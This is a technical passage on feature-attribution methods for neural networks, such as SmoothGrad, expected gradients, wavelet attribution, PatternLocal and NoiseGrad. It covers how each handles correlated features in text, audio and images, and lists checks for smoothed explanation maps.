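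The prompt about Dave comes from Miglani and colleagues' paper. Changing "Palm" alone would produce a city that doesn't exist in Florida, and the model's response might mean little. Replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" gives a real city but places it in Florida. If the city and state form a group, Captum can replace both and get "Seattle, WA". They suggest grouping the name and the pronoun for the same reason. The user can also supply a list of replacements to average over, which serves as a text version of the reference set in expected gradients.

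In one example, with city and state left separate, the Shapley values for the model's prediction that Dave plays golf were 1.08 for the city and 0.61 for the state. Shapley values are computed by adding one feature at a time, so the calculation includes prompts such as "Palm Coast, WA". The split between city and state therefore depends partly on how the model handles mismatched places. Treating city and state as one group avoids this but doesn't show which of the two matters more.

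With expected gradients, a user can add up the scores of "Palm", "Coast" and "FL" afterwards. The sum hides an arbitrary split of credit between the three tokens, but the gradients still come from blended embeddings. A user can group SmoothGrad scores in the same way, but the method still adds noise to each token independently.

### White noise on a pure tone

Digital audio stores the air pressure at regular intervals, often 16,000 times a second for speech. A pure tone of 440 Hz, the note to which orchestras tune, then takes about 36 samples per cycle. The correlation between samples k positions apart is

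cos(2π × 440 × k / 16,000)

In a steady tone that repeats about every 36 samples, adjacent samples have a correlation of 0.985. The correlation falls to nearly 0 for samples 9 apart, reaches −1 at 18 and returns to almost 1 at 36. It doesn't fade with distance as it does in photographs.

Now add SmoothGrad's noise at 15% of the range. A tone with amplitude A has a range of 2A, so σ = 0.3A. The tone's power is A²/2 and the noise's power is 0.09A², a ratio of 5.6, or about 7.4 decibels. A listener would hear the tone through a loud hiss. The noise changes the difference between adjacent samples by 0.42A on average, while the tone's own differences have a standard deviation of only 0.12A. (Both figures are standard deviations.)

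White noise spreads its power evenly from 0 to 8,000 Hz, so seven-eighths of it lies above 1,000 Hz, where the tone has no energy. Suppose part of a speech model detects the sound "s" by its energy above 4,000 Hz. The tone would never activate this detector, but half of the noise's power is in that range. The SmoothGrad map may then show how the detector responds to the noise rather than how the model processes the tone.

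The usual rule for σ is even less suitable for speech, because a few loud peaks set the range. If the typical level of a recording is a tenth of its peak, noise at 15% of the range has nine times the power of the speech. It makes more sense to set σ relative to the recording's typical level and to listen to a few noisy copies before computing a map.

A map of single samples is also hard to read, with or without noise. If a model's score is the energy at 440 Hz, its gradient is itself a 440 Hz wave, which passes through zero 880 times a second. SmoothGrad returns the same wave at any σ, because this model's gradient is linear in the input. The individual zeros have no meaning, because shifting the recording by a quarter of a cycle, about 0.6 milliseconds, would turn them into peaks without changing the score or the sound. For expected gradients, adding up the attributions over several cycles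 gives a more useful figure, as adding up entries does for a word. Another option is to attribute the score to wavelets, short waves at different frequencies.

Expected gradients have an advantage with audio because a blend of two recordings is both sounds at once, each at a lower volume, whereas a blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Many models receive such sound mixtures in normal use, but the mixtures are still unrealistic for a model trained only on isolated sounds.

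### A test on raw waveforms

In *Applicability evaluation of selected xAI methods for machine learning algorithms*, Dimitrova, Kozhuharov and Petkov (2025) compared four explanation methods on raw signals. They simulated the electrical pulses that particles produce in a crystal detector. Each signal lasts 1,024 nanoseconds and contains up to four pulses. A pulse rises within 10 nanoseconds and decays over about 300 nanoseconds, so its neighbouring values are strongly correlated. Three networks with different final layers had to find each pulse's arrival time and size.

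For SmoothGrad, Dimitrova and colleagues set σ to half the signal's maximum, which is far more than the usual 10% to 20% and enough to hide the smaller pulses in noise. SmoothGrad gave low values around the pulses for two of the networks and high values for the third, a difference they could not explain. They also describe n = 10 as the size of a window over which they averaged gradients, but in SmoothGrad n is the number of noisy copies, so it is unclear whether they tested the standard method.

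Occlusion gave a clearer result. Setting 18 consecutive values to zero increased the error most when the gap covered a pulse's rise or peak, and had little effect when it covered the decay. In a follow-up test, a whole pulse was hidden and then revealed one value at a time. The best network's error was lowest after 18 values were revealed, which matches the width of its last filter. The comparison is visual, without a score for each method, but it shows the benefit of changing a run of correlated samples together.

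### Spectrograms and overlapping windows

Many audio models work on a spectrogram instead of the raw samples. A spectrogram shows the strength of each frequency in short, overlapping windows of the recording. A common choice is a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second, each window has 400 samples and starts 160 samples after the previous one. Neighbouring windows therefore share 240 samples, or 60%, and windows two steps apart share 20%.

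The overlap between windows creates correlation even where the recording has none. For white noise and the usual Hamming window, which fades out at the edges, the energy at one frequency has a correlation of about 0.16 between neighbouring windows. Real sounds add much more correlation. A steady hum has nearly the same strength in every window, and a motor produces several related frequencies that rise and fall together.

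SmoothGrad on a spectrogram adds separate noise to every cell. One second of audio has 16,000 samples but gives about 19,700 cells, so the cells can't all vary freely, and no recording could produce almost any of the noisy copies. The noise also gives a silent cell a negative strength half the time, which is impossible. Models that use the logarithm of the strength avoid the negative strengths, but almost all of their noisy copies still match no possible recording.

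Different explanation methods can highlight very different features of the same audio. *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (Markert, Parracone and colleagues, 2022) applied three methods to the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, using 360 recordings. DeepSpeech represents each moment of sound with 26 coefficients. Saliency maps highlighted the lowest and some of the highest coefficients, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the lowest ten, and SHAP spread importance evenly over all 26. SHAP treated every coefficient at every moment as independent, although DeepSpeech processes 19 neighbouring moments at a time. Markert and colleagues had no correct answer for comparison, so they could not determine which map was right.

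### Removing frequency bands

In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) provide a numerical test by explaining a network that detects machine faults from sound. The network receives a spectrogram and returns an anomaly score. The test set has 200 recordings for each of 14 machine types, including fans, gearboxes and toy trains.

They divided the spectrogram into five bands, each 1,600 Hz wide. For every recording, they set one band at a time to zero and measured how much the anomaly score changed. They then averaged each method's attributions within each band and computed the rank correlation between these averages and the sizes of the score changes. A correlation of 1 means that both put the bands in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

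| Method | Overall rank correlation | Lowest and highest for a machine type |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 to 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 to 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 to 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 to 0.751 |

Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the activations in one of the network's later layers. SmoothGrad came last overall, though it beat integrated gradients on 4 of the 14 machine types. Buck and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's noise blurs differences between frequencies, and advise caution in using it for audio.

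The ranking is weaker evidence against SmoothGrad than it seems. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion, which, like the test, sets parts of the spectrogram to zero and records the change. Integrated gradients have a similar advantage because their reference was an all-zero spectrogram. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity, so it can rank a quiet band highly if the network would react strongly to a sound there, even though removing the band changes almost nothing. The test also leaves out the raw gradient, so we can't tell whether SmoothGrad's added noise lowered its score or whether any measure of sensitivity would have scored about 0.4.

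Correlation between the bands complicates the test. A network retrained without one band can often recover the missing information from related frequencies in the other bands, but without retraining, it can't. In a related experiment, Buck and colleagues retrained the network without one of the bands and measured how well it separated faulty from normal machines, on a scale where 50% is chance. On the development set, the network scored 73.5% with the full spectrogram, 63.0% without the lowest band and 76.8% without the highest.

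The paper is inconsistent about how it removed frequency bands for comparison with the attributions. Its overview mentions retraining, but its detailed description mentions only setting the band to zero in the input. If the networks were retrained, the changes in score partly reflect the new networks rather than the one the maps explain. If they were not, the original network was tested on spectrograms with an empty band, which no machine in the training data had produced.

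## Choosing a remedy for correlated features

A remedy can change the units of the explanation, the inputs the model is run on, the arithmetic applied to the result, or the model itself. Each fixes a different problem. For instance, using realistic samples doesn't stop a suppressor from getting credit, and a correction that removes this credit may assign credit to a feature the model ignores.

### Scoring groups of features

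When several features are near copies, the simplest remedy is to score them as one unit instead of dividing the credit among them. This makes sense for the two thermometers because the models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) make the same predictions, but a ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the general result that, when features are collinear, no ranking of all the individual features can be both faithful and stable.

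One way to score a group is to add up its members' attributions. XRAI does this for images by summing integrated gradients over regions. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a layer on top of integrated gradients, because the underlying attributions stay the same. Summing takes almost no compute and worked for small patches in Krell and colleagues' climate benchmark. But as with the tokens of a place name, it doesn't make the sampled inputs more realistic.

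The other way is to replace the whole group at once and run the model again, which can reveal an effect that single replacements miss. Suppose a score is the larger of two numbers, each measuring how strongly one of a dog's ears shows up, and both are 1. Covering either ear alone leaves the score at 1, so each seems irrelevant, but covering both lowers it to 0.

*An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity* (Shi, Du and Fan, 2020) builds this idea into the sampling step of LIME. Its method, LEDSNA, divides a photograph into superpixels (connected regions of similar colour) and links those that touch. Each sample switches on a set of superpixels that all touch one another. For text, a language parser finds words that depend on each other, and the method keeps or drops them together. LEDSNA then fits a nonlinear model to the network's outputs, whereas LIME fits a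 linear one.

The fitted model explained more of the variance in the outputs than LIME's did for 98.4% of 1,000 Chinese customer comments. This is weak evidence for grouping, because a nonlinear model would usually fit better even with LIME's own samples, and Shi and colleagues did not test the nonlinear model and the grouped samples separately. The image samples are also odd because each shows a small cluster of regions and hides the rest, since at most four regions in a flat picture can all border one another.

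*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) lists three sources for feature groups: domain knowledge, such as medical codes; clustering of the correlations in the data; and units taken from the model, such as patches. Clustering needs care with photographs, because if every pair of pixels with a correlation above 0.9 has to share a group, each pixel joins its neighbour and the whole picture becomes one group. Superpixels avoid this, but their borders follow colour, so a lesion that crosses a border is split between groups and can't get a score of its own.

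### Wavelets instead of pixels

A change of basis describes the same input with different numbers. A wavelet transform rewrites a signal as a sum of wavelets, each with its own position and scale. The simplest kind replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their scaled sum and scaled difference, then repeats the step on the sums, which form a smaller picture.

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, compute attributions for these numbers, the wavelet coefficients. Their wavelet attribution method works as follows:

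1. transform the input x into its coefficients z;
2. rebuild the input from z and run the model on it, so that the score becomes a function of z;
3. compute the gradient of the score with respect to z;
4. for the SmoothGrad version, add noise to x before step 1 and average the gradients over the noisy copies;
5. for the integrated gradients version, scale z up from zero, average the gradients on the way, and multiply by z.

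The result has a score for each position at each scale. In a photograph of an elephant, it can separate the fine texture of the skin from the broad outline of the ears. Adding up the scores at each scale shows how much a network depends on fine detail. In a comparison of ResNets on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the ordinary network relied more on fine scales than the networks trained on deliberately misleading inputs. Earlier work found the same thing but had to filter the images to do so.

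Kasmi and colleagues also compared the method with others in two tests. They inserted the top-ranked features into an empty input, where a higher score is better, and deleted them from the full input, where a lower score is better.

| Method | Sound: insertion, deletion | Images: insertion, deletion | Volumes: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.220, 0.154 | 0.148, 0.140 | 0.751, 0.742 |
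| SmoothGrad | 0.251, 0.067 | 0.129, 0.119 | 0.680, 0.731 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.267, 0.047 | 0.113, 0.113 | 0.666, 0.743 |
| Wavelet SmoothGrad | 0.449, 0.252 | 0.419, 0.097 | 0.718, 0.648 |
| Wavelet integrated gradients | 0.436, 0.260 | 0.447, 0.049 | 0.719, 0.621 |

The gain on images is large. For sound, the wavelet versions did best on insertion and worst on deletion, although the paper describes their deletion scores as equal to those of other methods. The raw gradient did better on insertion for the volumes, which were small 3D scans of adrenal glands.

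Wavelets reduce the correlation between features without removing it. Suppose neighbouring pixels in a row have a correlation of 0.95, which is multiplied by 0.95 for each further step apart. The sum and difference of a pair are then uncorrelated, and the differences within two neighbouring pairs have a correlation of −0.02. But the difference within a pair has a correlation of 0.39 with the broader difference between that pair and the next.

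The change of basis also leaves the samples as unrealistic as before, because step 4 adds the usual independent noise to each pixel. If the wavelets form an orthonormal basis, the signed result is exactly the wavelet transform of an ordinary SmoothGrad map. The integrated gradients version likewise uses the same dimmed copies of the picture as the ordinary method with a black reference, and differs only in what it multiplies by the gradient. The method helps a person see which patterns the model responds to and needs no extra gradients, but it can't be applied to text.

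### Sampling realistic inputs

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, made an early attempt at realistic samples by replacing patches of an image with plausible alternatives. They slid a 10 by 10 pixel window across the image and, at each position, drew ten new versions of the patch from a multivariate normal distribution conditioned on the surrounding pixels in a 14 by 14 square. They scored each patch by how much replacing it lowered the log odds of the class. If the probability is 0.8 with the original patch and averages 0.5 with the new versions, the odds fall from 4 to 1, and the patch scores log₂ 4 = 2. Each pixel's score is the average over all the patches that contain it.

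A patch now scores highly only if the network uses it and its surroundings don't predict it. When Zintgraf and colleagues instead filled the window with patches from other photographs, easily predicted pixels also got high scores, for example in a picture of a saxophone. They judged the maps by eye and preferred the conditional ones. In those maps, as with conditional Shapley values, a low score can mean either that the network ignores a patch or that the neighbours make it redundant. The method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

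For path methods, the aim is to avoid the double exposures between reference and input. Manifold Integrated Gradients, from Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, replaces the straight line with a path through pictures that a second model can generate. That model is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a short code and decode it again. Here the code has 9,216 numbers and the image 110,592. The method then does the following:

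1. encode the reference and the input;
2. draw a straight line between the two codes and place points along it;
3. move the points, for up to 300 rounds, to minimise the sum of squared differences between successive decoded pictures;
4. decode the points and add up the classifier's gradients along the path, each multiplied by the change in the pixel.

Step 3 approximates a geodesic, the shortest path through the images the decoder can produce. The images along this path are realistic because of the decoder, not because the path is short. If the decoder could produce every possible image, the shortest path would again be the straight line.

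One test in the paper uses the attributions to predict how the score changes when the input changes, and averages the squared error. On photographs of pets, the error was 7.65 for integrated gradients, 4.30 for integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies, and 1.86 for the new method. On flowers, the errors were 15.26, 9.81 and 3.46. The new method's maps were also more robust to images altered to produce a misleading explanation. However, the attack targeted the straight path used by integrated gradients, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design an attack against the new method's path.

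The larger problem is that the classifiers were trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs. The path therefore suited these classifiers unusually well, and the results don't show how the method works on a network trained on real images. The autoencoder also needed plain black and plain white images in its training data to reproduce the usual references.

The second model can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. If the decoder smooths away a small lesion, no image on the path, including the last, contains it, so the lesion receives no attribution even if the classifier depends on it. The attributions still add up, but to the score of the reconstruction rather than the original image, so comparing the two scores is an easy first check. Computation is a further obstacle for expected gradients, which would need a new path for every reference.

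Later methods choose the path in different ways. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a 2024 method that uses a diffusion model to keep the points on the path close to the training data. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists MA-GIG, which combines a learned manifold with a path that adapts to the classifier. Geodesic Integrated Gradients, as *FRInGe* explains, measures distance with the classifier's own derivatives. It needs no generative model, but its path avoids places where the classifier changes quickly, which may not be the places where pictures look unrealistic.

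### Adding correlated noise

SmoothGrad can keep its noisy copies closer to the data if the noise has the same correlations as the features. To produce such noise, we multiply independent random numbers by a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the noise. For an image, Σ is far too large to store, but filtering independent noise to match the average balance of broad and fine patterns in photographs has much the same effect. We can also subtract one random training image from another and scale down the difference. The covariance of this noise is exactly proportional to that of the data, though its distribution isn't normal.

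What this does to the smoothing follows from a short calculation, which is not a published finding. Let the model contain a ripple cos(k·x), where the wave vector k gives its direction and frequency. For normal noise ε with covariance Σ, the number k·ε is normal with variance kᵀΣk. Averaging over the noise therefore gives

E[cos(k·(x + ε))] = exp(−kᵀΣk/2) × cos(k·x)

Smoothing multiplies a ripple and its gradient by the same factor. With isotropic noise, this factor is exp(−σ²|k|²/2), whatever the direction of the ripple's wave vector k. With realistic noise, it depends on how much the data vary along k. If real inputs hardly vary in some direction, neither does the noise, so smoothing barely reduces ripples in that direction.

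Take the two features with a correlation of 0.99 again, and let u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 be their scaled difference. The model is

f = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 + 0.1 sin(20u)

Both kinds of noise below have a standard deviation of 0.2 for each feature. At u = 0 the exact results are:

| Noise | Share of the ripple that remains | Result for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | (2.12, −0.71) |
| Isotropic | 0.03% | (0.71, 0.71) |
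| Correlation 0.99 | 92% | (2.01, −0.60) |

The correlated noise barely changes u, so it leaves the map almost as rough as the raw gradient. To smooth as much along u as isotropic noise does, it would need a standard deviation of 2 per feature, twice the spread of the data. But in the earlier model with a bend just outside the data, correlated noise almost never reaches the bend, so it gives (1, 0), where isotropic noise gave (2.44, −1.44).

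The same trade-off applies to photographs. In the power-law example for image noise, the fine patterns receive more than 90% of the variance of white noise, but would receive only about 8% of the variance of noise correlated like the pixels of a photograph. A map made with the correlated noise would probably keep much more fine grain. The grain would be a true feature of the model near ordinary inputs, but many people use SmoothGrad to remove it. Computing a map with each kind of noise is a reasonable compromise, since a large difference between the two maps means that the explanation depends on directions in which the data rarely vary.

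### From weights to patterns

Instead of changing the samples, we can correct the result with the covariance matrix. The basis for this is Stein's identity. In one dimension, the density p(ε) of a normal distribution has the derivative −ε p(ε)/σ². Integrating by parts moves the derivative from the density to f:

E[ε f(x + ε)] = −σ² ∫ p′(ε) f(x + ε) dε = σ² E[f′(x + ε)]

The same steps for several features give

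Cov(ε, f(x + ε)) = Σ × E[∇f(x + ε)]

The average gradient on the right is a SmoothGrad map made with correlated noise. Its entries are weights, which show how the score changes with one feature while the others stay fixed. The left side shows how strongly each feature varies together with the score. Neuroscientists call the weights a filter and the left side a pattern. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes, following 2014 work by Haufe and others, that the two are guaranteed to point in the same direction only if the covariance is isotropic. Multiplying ordinary SmoothGrad's average gradient by its noise covariance only rescales it by σ².

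For a linear model with weights w, the pattern is Σw, with Σ taken from the data. It changes the earlier examples as follows:

| Model | Weights | Pattern Σw |
|---|---|---|
| Two thermometers | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Two thermometers | (10, −9) | (1, 1) |
| Signal and suppressor | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Uses x₁ only, correlation 0.99 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.99) |

The pattern is the same for both thermometer models, so retraining no longer moves the credit. The suppressor gets no credit. In the last row, however, a feature the model ignores gets almost as much credit as the one it uses. All these changes happen because the pattern describes both the data and the model.

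The correction also reduces the ripple that remains after smoothing with correlated noise. Multiplying (2.01, −0.60) by the covariance matrix of the data gives (1.42, 1.39), because the matrix shrinks the component along the rare direction. Anyone who wants only the pattern can instead compute the covariance between the noise and the score, which requires forward passes but no gradients.

Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A new model trained on these features has weights partway between the original weights and the pattern. With symmetric whitening, the new weights are Σ^(1/2)w. In the suppressor example, they are (0.89, −0.45), about halfway between the original weights (1, −1) and the pattern (1, 0).

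In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five such transforms with sixteen attribution methods on 8 by 8 versions of the XAI-TRIS images. On average, the three transforms most like the symmetric one raised scores on correlated backgrounds nearly to the level of those on uncorrelated backgrounds. But the gains varied widely between attribution methods, and in theory none of the three transforms removes a suppressor completely.

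Partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others don't predict, removes the suppressor's attribution in the two-variable case. But it was among the least effective transforms on the images, where each pixel has 63 others to regress on. Even with two variables, the complete system still depends on the suppressor, because the preprocessing subtracts x₂ from x₁ before the model receives either of them. Whitening also requires retraining, so it can't be used to explain a network already in use.

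### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the covariance correction to nonlinear models, one input at a time:

1. simplify the input if it has too many features, for example into superpixels;
2. explain the prediction with a local linear model, such as LIME's, which gives a list of weights w;
3. collect training examples and give more weight to those close to the explained input;
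4. compute the linear model's output ỹ = w·x for each example;
5. for each feature, divide its weighted covariance with ỹ by the weighted variance of ỹ plus a constant λ.

The constant λ keeps the result stable when there are few nearby examples. Step 4 uses the local model's output rather than the true label, because an explanation based on the label would describe the task regardless of what the network had learned.

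The main example is the earlier problem with two signals, where x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The gradient (0.5, 2, 1.5) ranked the suppressor x₃ above x₁. If all three hidden variables have variance 1, the covariances of x₃ with the features are 1, −1 and 1, so the third entry of Σw is 0.5 − 2 + 1.5 = 0. The other two entries stay at 0.5 and 2. The third entry is 0 at every input because the gradient always satisfies w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0.

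The proof uses the covariance of the whole data set, but step 3 gives nearby examples more weight, which changes the covariance. For normally distributed data and a Gaussian weighting of width h, the covariance becomes (Σ⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Scaled so that x₂ always gets 2, the results are:

| Examples used | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gradient) | 0.50 | 2 | 1.50 |
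| Whole data set | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| Gaussian weighting, h = 1 | 0.86 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Gaussian weighting, h = 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.00 |

With a narrow neighbourhood, the suppressor again outranks x₁. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to include the correlations but narrow enough for the local linear model to hold. In the paper's simulation of this problem, the suppressor's average score was close to zero, so a suitable width exists in that case.

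On 64 by 64 XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on the combination of two shapes or on a shape in a random position. With random positions and a correlated background, simple edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better. The best evidence that the correction works as intended comes from another test with the two-shape combination, in which Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced white background noise with correlated noise. Every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same.

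These comparisons favour PatternLocal in one respect, because it had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and the raw gradient had none. The researchers tuned each method's settings against the correct answers for a separate set of images, but a user with a real network has no such answers.

The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are mixed. The table gives the earth mover's distance to the true lesions and the share of attribution outside them, and lower is better for both.

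| Method | Distance, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Raw gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.158 | 0.554 |

With all scores included, PatternLocal did worse than the gradient methods. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that many weak scores spread over the superpixels caused this, and argue that people look only at the strongest regions anyway. When the test was restricted to those regions, PatternLocal had the best distance, but integrated gradients still placed more of its attribution inside the lesions on average, with very large variation between scans. The claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is too strong.

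The method needs representative training data near each explained input, which may be unavailable for private or rare cases. Each feature must also mean the same thing in every example. This is roughly true of brain scans in a standard position, but not of holiday photographs, where the pixel that shows a dog's nose in one picture shows grass in the next.

As with any pattern, a high score doesn't prove that the network uses the feature. Regressing on the local model's output ties the explanation to the network, but an unused feature still gets credit if it is nearly a copy of one that the network uses. Anyone who needs to know which inputs the network uses should keep the weights.

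### Noise on the weights

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) perturb the network's weights instead of the input. They multiply each weight by its own random number with a mean of 1, compute the gradient at the original input, and average the gradients over many such networks. They set the noise so that accuracy falls 5% of the way to chance, which for a ten-class network means a drop from 90% to 86%. A variant called FusionGrad also adds noise to the input, with half the usual noise level for each. It pairs each of ten noisy inputs with each of ten noisy networks, which requires 100 gradients.

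SmoothGrad's recommended noise significantly lowered accuracy in the experiments, which suggests that many noisy copies cross into other classes. This was one motive for the method. The methods were compared on their explanations of 256 images from a set of handwritten digits placed on random photographic backgrounds.

| Method | Attribution on the digit (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) |
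|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

The maps became much more stable, but the gains over SmoothGrad on the other two measures were small. Bykov and colleagues point out that NoiseGrad takes more computation than SmoothGrad, because a network usually has more weights than an image has pixels.

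NoiseGrad avoids unrealistic inputs but does little about correlation. In the thermometer model with weights (10, −9), the noisy weights still average to (10, −9), and a suppressor likewise keeps its weight. The noise also doesn't imitate retraining, which would move credit from one thermometer to the other while keeping the predictions the same. And the average describes slightly degraded copies of the network rather than the network in use.

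### Training penalties

Someone who is still training the model can ask for explanations that treat related features alike. An attribution prior adds a penalty λΩ to the training loss, where Ω measures how far the attributions depart from what the user expects, and λ sets its strength. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* gives one penalty for pixels and one for genes:

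Ω_pixel = sum of |φᵢ − φⱼ| over all neighbouring pixels i and j

Ω_graph = sum of Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)² over all pairs of genes i and j

Here φᵢ is the expected gradients attribution of pixel i for one image, and φ̄ᵢ is the average size of gene i's attributions over the data set. Wᵢⱼ is large if biologists know that genes i and j interact.

Among weights that add up to 1, only (0.5, 0.5) gives the thermometers a graph penalty of zero, so retrained models would agree on the split. That agreement comes from the penalty and is not evidence that both thermometers matter equally in the world.

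The pixel penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 85%. Erion and colleagues had allowed a loss of up to 10% when they chose λ. With a limit of 1%, the networks still became modestly more robust to noise. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from lost noise cancellation. To subtract a disturbance, a model needs weights of opposite sign on neighbouring pixels, and these often produce the differences in attribution that the penalty discourages.

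The graph penalty instead improved accuracy in a task that used gene activity to predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs. A network with the penalty outperformed both an ordinary network and a graph convolutional network, which builds the gene graph into its architecture. A randomly rewired graph brought no benefit, so the biological knowledge helped, not just the extra constraint. Applying the same penalty to raw gradients also made no significant difference. With the graph penalty on expected gradients, the top-ranked genes matched more known biological pathways, as expected from a penalty that spreads credit among related genes.

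A penalty is most useful when people have independent reasons to think that features should have similar importance. Adjacency between pixels is a weaker reason than a known interaction between genes, because neighbouring pixels should differ in importance at an object's edge.

### Matching the remedy to the question

| Question | Suitable data | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this region, phrase or sound matter as a whole? | Images, text, audio | Replace the group as one unit | No information about its members |
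| Does the model use fine detail or broad shapes? | Images, audio, volumes | Wavelet attribution | Samples remain unrealistic |
| Does this patch add anything to its surroundings? | Images | Conditional patch sampling | Slow, and redundant patches score low even if the model uses them |
| What produces the difference from a reference, along realistic inputs? | Images for which a good generative model exists | Manifold Integrated Gradients | The second model may be wrong |
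| How does the model respond to ordinary variation? | Tables, images, steady signals | SmoothGrad with correlated noise | Little smoothing in rare directions |
| Which features carry the signal that the model has found? | Tables, fixed sensors, aligned scans | Covariance correction or PatternLocal | Credit for features the model ignores |
| Does the explanation survive small changes to the weights? | Any input to a neural network | NoiseGrad | Describes altered networks |
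| How can a new model treat related features alike? | Genes with known interactions, images | Attribution prior | Retraining, and possibly lower accuracy |

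## Checking a smoothed explanation before relying on it

A smoothed map looks cleaner than a raw one even when it is wrong, so its appearance is weak evidence that it is right. Six checks test different aspects of the map, starting with the seed check because sampling error can make most of the others fail.

| Check | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat with new random seeds | There are enough samples | Whether the settings and method suit the question |
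| Vary σ | The result doesn't depend on one noise level | Whether unrealistic noise affects it at every level |
| Test completeness (expected gradients) | The total is right | How the credit should be divided |
| Retrain the model | Different training runs lead to the same features | Whether those features are related to the target |
| Randomise the weights | The map depends on what the network learned | Whether it describes this correctly |
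| Compare with a variant that respects correlation | Unrealistic samples have little effect | Whether a suppressor gets credit |

### New seeds and noise levels

Suppose two SmoothGrad maps of the same image, each from 25 samples, have a correlation of 0.6 across the pixels. Each map is the exact map plus its own sampling error. If V is the variance of the exact map across the pixels and E is the variance of the error, the correlation is V/(V + E), so E must be two-thirds of V. Averaging the two maps gives a 50-sample map and halves the error variance to V/3. The reliability of this map, meaning its expected correlation with another 50-sample map, is

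V/(V + V/3) = 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75

A user with 50 sampled gradients can check the smoothed map without computing more gradients, by splitting them into two halves, averaging each half and correlating the two averages. If that correlation is 0.6, the full 50-sample map has a reliability of 0.75, and its correlation with the exact map is √0.75, or about 0.87. A reliability of 0.95 would take about 317 samples.

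Maps from separate runs should be compared with their signs kept. If the exact gradient were zero everywhere but the sampling error were ten times larger on one half of the picture, two signed maps would have a correlation of 0. Their absolute values would have a correlation of about 0.41, because both would be larger on the half where the gradient is erratic. With expected gradients, each run should also draw new references.

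A stable map can still be wrong. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations* that the most stable explanation gives the same numbers for every input. An edge detector also produces the same map for every seed, without using the network.

Dividing the correlation between maps at different noise levels by their reliability removes the effect of sampling error. If maps at 10% and 20% noise have a correlation of 0.6 and each has a reliability of 0.75, the exact maps have a correlation of 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. This assumes the two maps use separate random noise.

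An artefact can persist at every noise level tested. In the earlier two-feature model with a bend just outside the data, the SmoothGrad value of x₂ is −0.17 for σ = 0.1, −1.44 for σ = 0.2 and −2.98 for σ = 0.4. All three values are negative, although x₂ has no effect near almost all real inputs.

### Completeness and retraining

In the completeness check for expected gradients, the acceptable gap depends on the sampling error of the total. If the totals from single gradients have a standard deviation of 3, the average of 200 has a standard error of 0.21. A gap of 0.3 would be consistent with sampling error, but a gap of 2 would suggest a mistake, such as explaining the raw class score and comparing the total with a probability.

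Retraining the model can reveal whether credit moves between correlated features. If it does, this weakens conclusions about the data or the world more than conclusions about the original network.

### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and others proposed replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputing the map. If the map explains what the network learned, it should change substantially. A second version trains the network on shuffled labels. Sarpong and Commey list SmoothGrad, raw gradients and integrated gradients as passing both versions in published tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, fails both. They describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

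The result can depend on the sign convention. Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50 and measured the rank correlation between the maps from before and after.

| Map | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Absolute values | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

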